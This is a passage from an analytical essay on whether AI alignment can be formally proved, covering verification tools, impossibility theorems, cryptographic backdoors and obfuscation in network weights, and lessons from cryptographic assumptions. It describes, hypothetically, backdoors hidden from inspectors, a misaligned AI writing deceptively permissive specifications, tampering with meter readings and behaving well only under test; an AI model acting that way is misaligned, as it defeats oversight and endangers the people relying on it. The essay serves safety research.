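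In late 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA dropped the part of the plan that would have paid a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning abilities the programme needed. Dalrymple explained in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that he now expected many of these abilities to arrive soon without the programme's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, confirms in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from this work to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. Ammann also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

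ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their targets include systems that contain AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices. Such proofs could limit what a misaligned AI can do, but proving that an AI's code is correct does not show that the AI is aligned. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says it cannot replace work on AI safety.

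### What cheap proofs change

The programme's assumption that AI would soon become good at proving theorems has held up well so far. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described an AI model's attempts at ten research problems and noted that such proofs were hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. This time the company also released proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quartz (2026) reported that these proofs contained no gaps.

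Sources disagree about what the results cost. Simon Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each one cost less than $2,000, and adds that the company did not reveal what it spent on problems its model failed to solve. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* puts the total for all ten at about $2,000. In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

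AI is also making verification tools easier to build. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write a neural network verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes a safer way to use AI, in which a language model writes the rules for calculating limits on a network's layers and a separate solver checks that each rule is valid in every case.

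A separate checker lets people use a proof without trusting the AI that found it. They still have to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Verified programming provides some evidence for this. Sosso and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Code could solve nearly all the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark for writing programs with proofs, but they also found mistakes in benchmark specifications.

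For software written with a proof in mind, and for simple controllers like the one at the waterworks, stating the theorem and modelling the world are now almost the only hard parts of proving safety. For trained networks, finding a proof is hard too. The 77 vision-transformer properties that α,β-CROWN failed to prove have exact specifications and need no world model, and the networks are tiny by current standards. Gross and colleagues also knew exactly what they wanted to prove, but their shorter proofs lost much of the accuracy because the researchers could not fully explain the weights.

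Better AI mathematicians may find explanations that people have missed, but they cannot find a short proof where none exists. A network's success might depend on so many unrelated details of its weights that any proof would be enormously long. Developers could avoid this problem by having AI write programs designed so that their properties can be proved, as in Tegmark's example, if such programs can do what networks do.

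They might also ask AI to write the specifications. But a misaligned AI could write one that looks right but permits something harmful, and Lean would accept a valid proof that the system meets it. Ammann's plan includes tools that help people look for hidden assumptions and counterexamples in a specification before they rely on it. An engineer might notice, for example, that the waterworks specification limits pH but not lead.

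## Impossibility results and what they rule out

Some networks may have no short proof of good behaviour. Several papers go further and claim that mathematics rules out proving alignment in general. This could mean that no single method works for every system, or that no system can be proved aligned. Kosoy asked for a proof about one specific algorithm, so what she asked for is impossible only if the obstacle applies to every system.

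### A test for every possible system

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Suppose such a test existed. It could be used to write a program C that reads the text of any program P and tests whether P would stop if given its own text. If P would stop, C runs for ever. Otherwise, C stops. When C is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when it runs for ever, which is impossible, so the test cannot exist.

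This applies to alignment because, for any program *p*, one could build an AI for the waterworks that runs *p* in its own memory, touches nothing else while *p* runs, and poisons the aquifer if *p* ever stops. This AI does harm exactly when *p* stops. No test can correctly sort every AI into harmful and harmless, because such a test would also decide, for any program, whether it stops.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment by treating "aligned" as a set of acceptable behaviours. Suppose that doing nothing is unacceptable but the behaviour of some useful program *f* is acceptable. For any program *p*, we can build one that first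 runs *p* and then behaves like *f*. The new program is aligned if *p* stops, and otherwise it never does anything, so a test for alignment would again decide whether *p* stops. The theorem covers only behaviour and doesn't rule out tests of a program's description, such as an easy check that it has at most 100 states.

These results don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct. By the same argument, no single test can tell for every program whether it sorts lists, yet insertion sort can be proved correct in a paragraph. A designer can choose to build only systems that come with a proof, and the steps of a proof can be checked mechanically. This policy rejects some harmless systems, including AIs that run a program *p* that never stops for reasons nobody can discover.

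*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of AI alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) recommends that developers build AI from operations already proved aligned and require that it always halts. If an AI always halts and has finitely many possible inputs, someone could in principle run it on all of them. The difficulty is finding operations that remain safe when combined, since adding a little acid may be safe even though adding it a thousand times is not.

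Gumbau Mezquita replies that the restriction to finite machines doesn't help. Exhaustive search can check a single finite configuration, but a theorem of Trakhtenbrot implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds in all finite configurations. This is another result about all properties at once, and a particular property can still be easy to prove across infinitely many finite cases. The proof for the sorting program, for example, covers lists of every finite length.

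### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, a revised version of the paper that contrasted measurement with proof, lists three properties that one would want in a procedure for certifying AI:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
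- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights.

No procedure can have all three unless P = NP. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem rules this out whether or not P = NP. Agarwal notes that today's language models are not such systems, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, the obstacle is that verification is NP-hard.

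The problem is hard because networks can imitate logical formulas. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) takes a formula with true-or-false variables and constructs a system that acts safely when the formula is true and unsafely when it is false. The system is safe on every input exactly when the formula is true in every case. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and every known method needs a search of that kind for some formulas.

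Agarwal also argues that a verifier with limited time can try only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could always behave well on those and badly on others. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so those nine tests cannot distinguish the aligned system from the misaligned one.

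This argument assumes that the verifier never looks inside the system. A verifier that reads θ knows the answer. Even without reading it, one test at *x* = 0.05 settles every case except θ = 0.05. The verifiers in the 2026 competition read the weights, and each proof covered a continuous range of inputs. Finite evidence therefore does not rule out proof in general, but NP-hardness alone establishes the trilemma.

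A designer has to give up soundness, completeness or tractability. Exact solvers are intractable for large networks but acceptable for small ones. Most evaluations of language models are unsound because they rely on test scores that a misaligned system might also achieve. Faster verifiers are incomplete because they sometimes answer "don't know" about a system that is aligned.

Agarwal illustrates the last choice with a network of 32 hidden neurons, trained to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. A fast method of calculating limits on the output certified up to 49% of the square, but could not certify 64% or more. But the network was right at only 95% of the points on a grid, so the property may not hold across the whole square, in which case the verifier was right not to certify it.

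Completeness is the best property to give up for Kosoy's purposes, because she needs only one certified system, and a designer whose system fails verification can change it and try again. The risk is that the verifier will be unable to certify any system capable enough to matter.

### Weights that hide what they do

Somebody might also have designed a network's weights to defeat a verifier. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the person who trains a network can plant a *backdoor*, a secret way to change its answers. In their most general construction, the network checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest. If so, it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only the attacker can produce the signatures, so nobody else can set off the backdoor by trying inputs. Someone who read the weights might still notice the signature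 check. For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor even from people who could see all the weights and the training data.

A small example shows how full inspection can fail. A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. Suppose the seeds have 128 bits and the outputs 256. An AI contains a 256-bit string *y*, and it poisons the aquifer if anyone gives it a seed that produces *y*.

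If the builder chose *y* at random, the chance that some seed produces it is at most 2¹²⁸/2²⁵⁶, or about one in 3 × 10³⁸, so the AI is almost certainly harmless. If the builder made *y* from a secret seed, anyone who knows the seed can trigger the disaster. An efficient inspector who could tell these two AIs apart could also tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, which is impossible if the generator is secure.

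The inspector can still see that the AI contains a suspicious check, but *program obfuscation* could hide this too. It rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its workings are unintelligible. Under one form, indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient inspector can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same length and always give the same outputs. The AI with a random *y* almost certainly behaves exactly like an AI with no check, so the two look alike once obfuscated. The AI with the secret seed looks like the one with the random *y*, and therefore also like the one with no check.

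These arguments depend on unproved assumptions. Secure generators require that some problems are hard in typical cases, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Obfuscation requires further assumptions, and the known constructions are far too slow for large networks.

The arguments also concern worst-case weights. They show that deceptive weights exist and that an attacker could make some, but not that gradient descent would produce them. A sound verifier would certify neither such a system nor its harmless counterpart. The problem becomes more serious if a misaligned AI designs its successor, or if training produces something equally obscure. ARC hopes to avoid obfuscation by following a network through training instead of inspecting only the finished weights.

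Yao claims that no alignment technique that preserves a system's capabilities can reliably remove a cryptographic backdoor. The theorem is that for each such technique somebody can construct a system that defeats it, though different techniques may require different systems. If the waterworks rounds each meter reading before the AI receives it, a trigger hidden in the last few digits no longer works, even though nobody has found it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can hide the trigger somewhere else, so the outcome depends on whether the attacker chooses the trigger before or after the waterworks chooses its defense.

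### Agreeing on many objectives

An AI with nothing to hide still has to find out what people want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. A group of *N* agents, some human and some artificial, each have private knowledge. They exchange messages, such as ratings, until their estimates of *M* objectives agree to within ε with high probability. For the hardest sets of objectives, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

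*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε).

The bound holds even if every agent is perfectly rational and cooperative and has unlimited computing power. Suppose one user and one AI need to agree on five objectives to within 0.01. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant of proportionality, the formula gives 5 × 4 × 6.64, or about 133 bits.

In Nayebi's extreme case, there is one objective for every state the world could be in. Thirty yes-or-no facts distinguish about a billion states, and the corresponding billion objectives would take about 27 billion bits. If the user supplied half of those bits by answering one yes-or-no question every second, she would need more than 400 years. For agents with limited computing power, the time can grow exponentially with the number of states.

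Nayebi concludes that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable, and recommends small sets of widely shared objectives, such as those in the corrigibility theorem. This conclusion holds for unrelated objectives, but real objectives overlap. Someone who wants no lead in her water probably wants no arsenic either, so one answer can settle many questions. Intent alignment also doesn't require agreement on everything in advance. A secretary who doesn't know which hotel her boss prefers can ask when the boss needs one.

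### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about an AI may stop applying when the AI changes its own program. Gumbau Mezquita considers a fixed rule for self-modification that makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its safety status. This again applies Rice's theorem, here to the property of remaining safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that safety and generality are therefore incompatible.

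That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the waterworks controller rewrites its dosing rule every night, but a fixed final step reduces any total dose above 2.5 to 2.5. Even if the controller keeps changing forever, a one-line proof shows that every version stays within the limit.

The harder case is an AI that can replace every part of itself, including the part that checks proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with such systems called the *Löbian obstacle*. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee all the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. The AI would have to prove the second claim in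 T.

Löb's theorem shows that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only when T already proves S. The theorem follows from a result of Gödel, which Gumbau Mezquita also uses, that a consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add "S is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove S.
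3. If T does not prove S, adding "S is false" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. "S is false" therefore contradicts T, which means that T proves S.

An AI that reasons in a proof system T can trust its successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could already prove in T, without relying on that trust, that the action is safe. It therefore has no general reason to approve a successor that also uses T.

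One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ with the extra axiom that T₀ is consistent, let T₂ add the consistency of T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁ can then trust T₀'s proofs of claims such as "this program will never order a dose above 2.5". If the claim were false, running the program would eventually show it, so T₀ could prove it false and, being consistent, could not also prove it true. Similarly, an AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but the hundredth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another in this way.

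Another approach replaces proof with probability, giving up the certainty that made proofs attractive. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a *logical inductor*, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and learns to trust its own future beliefs in a limited sense. Designers can also keep a small part of the system fixed, such as the limit on the controller's dose, and prove that no later version can bypass it.

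The obstacle limits what an AI can prove about its successors in its own system. People can use stronger axioms to prove things about the AI, including that it will approve only certain kinds of successor. They would still have to trust those axioms, as mathematicians already do.

### Claims about every system

Yao comes closest to claiming that no system can be safe. Yao says that the safe settings of a network's weights have *measure zero*, meaning they occupy none of the space of possible settings, just as a line occupies none of the area of a page. If so, training would almost never find a safe setting.

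Yao's proof that safe weight settings fill no space contradicts itself. It assumes that a network's margin of safety changes continuously with its weights. If a network has a margin of 0.2 and needs only 0.1, every sufficiently small change to its weights leaves it safe, so the safe settings around it fill some space. The two-neuron controller is a counterexample. Its weights were 2 for acid and 1 for alkali, but any weights between 0 and 2.5 would keep the total dose within the limit of 2.5. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

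Even if the set of safe models had measure zero, training could still reach it, because training does not choose weights at random. In the earlier example of a model that scores plans, better training data forced one weight to 1 and the other to 0. That single point has measure zero in the space of weights, but gradient descent approaches it from any starting weights.

Another of Yao's theorems states that for any list of alignment techniques, some system resists them all. But the theorem does not require a technique to preserve any capabilities, so the list could include replacing the system with a program that does nothing. Though useless in practice, that technique makes every system harmless.

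The hardness result is sound, but narrower than the paper suggests. Yao says that it holds even if a small error rate is allowed, but the proof requires that rate to be less than one input in 2*ᵐ*. If the allowed rate is one in a billion, an evaluator can test the system on random inputs, however large *m* is. A system that fails more often than that has at most about a 1% chance of passing 4.6 billion random tests. Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a misaligned system may seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that no proof exists.

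*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) relies partly on Agarwal's and Yao's hardness results. Großmann acknowledges that these worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify, and that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The paper also cites evidence that present methods of monitoring and training fail, such as a proof by Ball and colleagues that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. This evidence makes success look difficult, but it does not cover every system someone might design.

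| Claim | What it covers | Whether it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yao: checking perfect safety is intractable | No fast method for all systems | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| Yao: finite audits are incomplete | For each set of tests, some unsafe system passes | Yes, if the auditor sees only the test results |
| Yao: no universal alignment technique | For each list of techniques, some system resists them all | No, because installing an idle program always works |
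| Yao: safe policies have measure zero | Almost no system at all | No, because small changes can leave a safe system safe |
| Großmann: alignment is not solvable | No general guarantee for complex systems in open-ended use | Proved only as a limit on general methods |
| Großmann: alignment is not sufficient | Some groups of aligned systems cause harm | Plausible, though the experiments do not prove it |

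A single example would prove the last claim. Two towns might each have an AI that pumps as much water as its users want, and together the AIs might empty a shared aquifer. Großmann cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which groups of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the cited studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. If the claim is right, an alignment theorem about one system would be less useful but still possible.

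One result that Großmann cites does apply to every system that meets its condition. Mattsson and colleagues show, in a game-theoretic model, that if an AI cannot tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones. Nobody can prove that such an AI fully helps well-meaning users without helping malicious ones, because none does. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to decide how much help to withhold.

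## How conjectures serve in place of proofs in cryptography

Kosoy's fallback, a precise conjecture with a great deal of evidence behind it, already works in cryptography. Banks and phone makers protect messages with codes whose security nobody has proved outright. Cryptographers have spent decades arguing about which unproved statements to trust, and they have sometimes been badly wrong.

### Why people believe that P ≠ NP

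Suppose a water network has 300 valves, each open or closed, and must meet a list of conditions. Each condition specifies positions for three valves and holds if at least one of the three is in its specified position. An engineer can check a proposed setting by going down the list. Finding a setting that satisfies every condition may be much harder because, as with the 300-variable formulas described earlier, there are far too many settings to try them all.

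P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The valve problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

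One reason to believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems is that people have searched for one for decades and failed. Since the early 1970s, researchers have identified thousands of these problems, in fields from timetabling to chip design, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Many of the people who searched only wanted to solve a practical problem in their own field and had no stake in the conjecture.

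P = NP would also have astonishing consequences. A computer can check a Lean proof quickly, so with a practical method for solving NP problems it could find proofs about as easily as it checks them. Cryptography as we know it would be impossible, as a guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever pointed out. This is weaker evidence against P = NP than the record of failure, since astonishing things are sometimes true.

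The conjecture also fits other results closely. A random setting of the valves violates a given condition only if all three of its valves are wrong, which happens one time in eight. On average it therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions, and a fast method can always find a setting that does at least this well. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed amount more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every condition. If P = NP, a fast method could find that setting, and it would be odd that the known methods stop exactly where the hardness proof begins. The known methods and the hardness proofs meet in the same way for many other problems. Researchers have improved both, and no fast method has ever achieved a guarantee that was proved NP-hard.

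The lack of a proof does little to weaken this evidence, because researchers have shown that several of the main techniques for proving such results cannot settle the question.

### A stronger assumption

Cryptography needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which implies only that every fast method for solving an NP-complete problem fails on some cases. Those cases might be so rare that nobody ever meets one. A cipher is useful only if a key chosen at random is almost always hard to find.

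One common assumption is that large numbers are hard to factor. The cryptographer Moni Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), states it with three parameters. Choose two *n*-bit prime numbers at random and multiply them to get *N*. The assumption is that, for every algorithm A that runs for at most time *t*,

Pr[A finds the two primes from *N*] ≤ ε,

where the probability covers both the choice of primes and any random choices that A makes. This could be false even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete. A large quantum computer could factor quickly, which is why cryptographers have been looking for replacements.

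### How a reduction works

A *reduction* proves that a code is secure if an assumption like this one is true. One example uses the pseudorandom generator described earlier, which turns a 128-bit seed into 256 bits that look random. The head of the waterworks and an engineer share a secret random seed. To send a 256-bit message, the head generates 256 bits from the seed and flips the message's bits wherever the generated string has a 1. The engineer generates the same string and flips the same bits back.

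Security can be defined by a test in which an eavesdropper chooses two messages. The sender tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and shows the encrypted message to the eavesdropper, who guesses which of the two it was. The code is secure if no fast eavesdropper can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

Suppose some eavesdropper is right 60% of the time. Anyone could then use that eavesdropper to test whether a string *r* is truly random or came from the generator:

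1. Ask the eavesdropper for two messages and toss a coin to pick one.
2. Encrypt it with *r* and show the result to the eavesdropper.
3. If the guess is right, answer "generated". Otherwise, answer "random".

If *r* is truly random, the encrypted message is equally likely to be any string, whichever message the coin picked, so the eavesdropper is right exactly half the time. If *r* came from the generator, the eavesdropper is right 60% of the time. The test therefore answers "generated" 10 percentage points more often for generated strings than for random ones, and it takes only slightly longer than the eavesdropper. If no fast test can achieve a difference of more than 0.0001 percentage points, no eavesdropper of about the same speed can be right more than 50.0001% of the time.

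The proof covers every eavesdropping strategy, including ones nobody has thought of, and leaves only one mathematical statement unproven, which is about the generator. Håstad and three colleagues showed how to build a generator from any *one-way function*, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the assumption about the generator can be replaced by the assumption that a one-way function exists.

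Kosoy has this division of labour in mind when she compares alignment theory to cryptography. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she writes that a proof in a model reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, though it does not give absolute confidence. She prefers this to a chain of informal steps, any of which might be wrong or hide an assumption. She also warns that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

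The code above has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, but if the head of the waterworks derives the seed from her date of birth, an attacker has to try only about 36,500 dates to cover a century. If she encrypts two messages with the same seed, an eavesdropper can compare the results and see exactly where the messages differ. The theorem is still true in both cases, but it applies only to a random seed used for a single message.

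### What makes a conjecture worth relying on

Naor wanted assumptions that somebody could publicly refute. In his scheme, the designer of a code publishes a challenge that anyone could solve, and prove they had solved, if the assumption were false. Factoring answers are easy to check by multiplication, but a single factoring challenge may not expose a false assumption. Suppose the assumption is that no attacker can factor more than one product in a million, and an attacker can factor two in a million. The assumption is false, but the attacker would almost certainly fail on a single random product. Given 2.3 million random products, the attacker would have about a 99% chance of factoring at least one. Naor's solution is to publish a short formula that describes a large set of numbers and let the attacker choose which to factor.

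Other assumptions are harder to refute, and Naor grades them by how much work it takes to check a claimed refutation.

| Assumption | How somebody could show that it is false | Naor's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Solve a short challenge that anyone can check | Efficiently falsifiable |
| A generator's output looks random | Sort a long list of strings into random and generated, with the challenger holding the answers | Falsifiable |
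| Nobody can forge a given type of signature | Hand over a program, which the challenger runs to see whether it forges one | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know a certain secret | No known way | None of these |

The last assumption is awkward to refute because it states that for every program that produces the pair, another program exists that also outputs the secret. A critic would have to find a program that produces the pair and then show that no such companion program exists. Some of ARC's conjectures about neural networks also assert that something exists for every network of a certain kind.

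An assumption should also be simpler than the claim it supports. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, propose relying on assumptions that are independent of the schemes built on them. Otherwise the field may prove that a scheme is secure only by assuming that it is secure. In practice, people accept some exceptions. Naor notes that AES, a standard method of encryption, seems to rest on no simpler assumption than its own security, but it is several orders of magnitude faster than methods based on factoring.

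Simple assumptions are especially useful when a claim is hard to believe. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) explains that such proofs exist for hard problems if one-way functions exist, although intuition suggests otherwise. People can easily judge whether some processes are hard to reverse, so the reduction replaces a judgement they would probably get wrong with one they can make sensibly.

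Partial results can support a conjecture. The *discrete logarithm problem* is to find *x* from *g* and *gˣ* in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus. Suppose a method solves 1% of random cases. To solve any particular case, one can multiply *gˣ* by *gʳ*, where *r* is a random number. The result, *g*^(*x* + *r*), is a random case, so trying new values of *r* until the method succeeds takes about a hundred tries on average. Subtracting *r* from the answer then gives *x*. So for a fixed *g* and modulus, random cases are nearly as hard as the hardest ones.

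Finally, people have to want to refute the conjecture. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who have long criticised their colleagues' use of proofs, point out that an obscure assumption can survive because nobody cares about it. If a researcher breaks the assumption but not the code, the code's promoters can produce a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the researcher has wasted the effort. Koblitz and Menezes therefore prefer assumptions that are equivalent to the security of the code, so that breaking one breaks the other.

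### The fall of SIKE

SIKE was a candidate to replace codes that quantum computers could break. It was based on SIDH, which Jao and De Feo introduced in 2011 as a method for two parties to agree on a secret key. Each party starts from the same elliptic curve, follows a secret chain of maps called *isogenies*, and publishes the curve where the chain ends. Recovering such a chain from its two ends is believed to be hard even for a quantum computer. But for the method to work, each party must also publish where its chain sends certain points on the starting curve.

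Castryck and Decru (2023), in a talk called *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, listed earlier attacks. The best general attack took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime. For the smallest version of SIKE proposed as a standard, which used a 434-bit prime, that is roughly 4 × 10³² steps. A computer performing a billion steps per second would need more than ten quadrillion years. Other attacks worked only against unusual parameters or keys reused without precautions.

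On 5 July 2022 SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Twenty-five days later Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, published a method for recovering its secret key. A message on NIST's forum that day, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* by Doge Protocol (2022), reported that their program took about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break the 434-bit version. A later version of the program took about ten. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gave times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three larger versions of SIKE. He also noted that the program could solve in less than five minutes a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

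The attack used the extra points that each party published, together with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed. A second team independently found a similar attack. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, that team's paper, also proves a limit on the attack's running time when the attacker knows enough about the starting curve.

SIKE had met most of the criteria above. Its assumption was exact, the challenge was public, and able people had tried to break it for eleven years. A year before the attack, a cryptographer had published a paper in its defence that cited a decade of work on the isogeny problem. But much of that work concerned finding a chain from its two ends alone, a problem the attack made no easier. SIKE needed the chain to stay hidden even from an attacker who also sees the extra points. People can easily become too confident in a conjecture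 because of evidence that supports only a similar, more famous one.

The refutation went well because anyone could run the program and see that it recovered the key, and because it came before NIST had made SIKE a standard. *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH* (2022) recommended pausing any deployment and observed that it was better to discover the weakness then than after people had built real systems on the method.

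### The dispute over "provable security"

A security proof can mislead even when its assumptions are true. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is of limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing papers. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) collected fifteen years of examples of proofs with bad assumptions, proofs with errors, definitions that left out what attackers do, and descriptions that did not match the system in use.

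Bluetooth pairing is an example of a mismatched description. When two devices connect, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. The owner then checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke the procedure.

The devices computed the six-digit number from the first coordinates only. An attacker who intercepted the messages could change both second coordinates to zero, and the numbers on the two screens would still match. In a quarter of cases both devices then ended up with zero as their secret key. The procedure analysed in Lindell's proof treated each point as a single object and computed the number from the whole point, so the attack would have failed against it.

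Errors in proofs are also common. Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for important methods, seven of which were published at the field's two most prestigious conferences. The proof for the encryption method OCB2 came out in 2004, and the method became an international standard in 2009, but practical attacks followed only in 2018. Checking proofs by computer could catch most such errors, but a checker would still have accepted a correct proof about the wrong version of Bluetooth.

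Goldreich, who called the 2004 criticisms "utterly wrong", replied that rigour matters more in cryptography than anywhere else. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer did not expect, so the designer cannot rely on intuition about normal conditions. Goldreich thinks designers can justify assumptions only about how much an attacker can compute, not about which strategy the attacker will use. In *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, Wikström (2019) also thinks the approach is sound if people choose assumptions carefully. Wikström observes that a party that breaks one assumption can reduce people's trust in any other, and supports more research on *combiners*, which join several codes so that an attacker has to break all of them.

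Koblitz and Menezes disagree with Goldreich less than the tone of the debate suggests. They accept that proofs impose discipline, rule out whole types of attack and sometimes reveal weaknesses in a design, but they would rather call proofs "arguments" so that outsiders feel free to question them. Goldreich asks for clear definitions, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument connecting them, and most of the failures that Koblitz and Menezes describe occurred because one of these was missing. Their examples are a good reason to distrust the word "proven" in an advertisement but a weaker reason to do without proofs, because a written proof helps people find what went wrong. After the attack on Bluetooth, for example, researchers could identify exactly how the product differed from the proof.

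### Whether the analogy holds for alignment

Goldreich defends rigour for much the same reason as Kosoy, who wanted mathematics because a very capable AI may bring about situations that nobody foresaw. Goldreich's concern is that an attacker will bring them about. But Goldreich assumes almost nothing about how anyone behaves, whereas the alignment theorems proved so far assume a great deal. Kosoy's 2019 theorem, for example, assumes an advisor who never steps into a trap in any state.

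Naor hoped that cryptographers would someday find falsifiable assumptions about physical devices and human users. The assumption about the advisor shows why these are hard to get. Researchers could give people puzzles that contain known traps, and anyone who fell into one would refute the assumption for that person. But the theorem also covers states that only the AI would bring about, and researchers can't test people this way there because nobody knows which actions are fatal. An assumption about people can also stop being true. A user may become more trusting after a year of using an AI, while factoring a given number remains as hard as before.

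Kosoy accepts that checking such assumptions may require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology. An alignment conjecture would therefore have a mathematical part that people could attack as they attack factoring, and an empirical part that they would have to test by experiment. The mathematical part can work much as conjectures do in cryptography. For example, Kosoy's conjecture that AIXI's behaviour fixes its utility function in a local sense was precise enough that somebody could show it was false as stated. But few mathematicians study her agenda, although an organisation called ALTER has offered a prize for work on it, so the failure to refute one of its conjectures is much weaker evidence than the failure to find a fast way to factor.

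Also, failed attacks are evidence only if people would notice a successful one. Castryck and Decru could show that they had the secret key. In the earlier example, the AI adjusts the meters, so years of clean readings would look like a record of success. Naor's scheme requires a program that accepts or rejects a claimed refutation, and nobody can write that program for alignment until there is an agreed specification of "aligned".

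Another difference is that a deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, whereas a number is as hard to factor in a competition as when a bank uses it. With discrete logarithms, a method that works well on random cases can also be used to solve any other case in the same group, by disguising that case as a random one and recovering its answer from the result. Nobody knows how to disguise a dangerous new situation as a random familiar one and then recover the right action from the AI's response.

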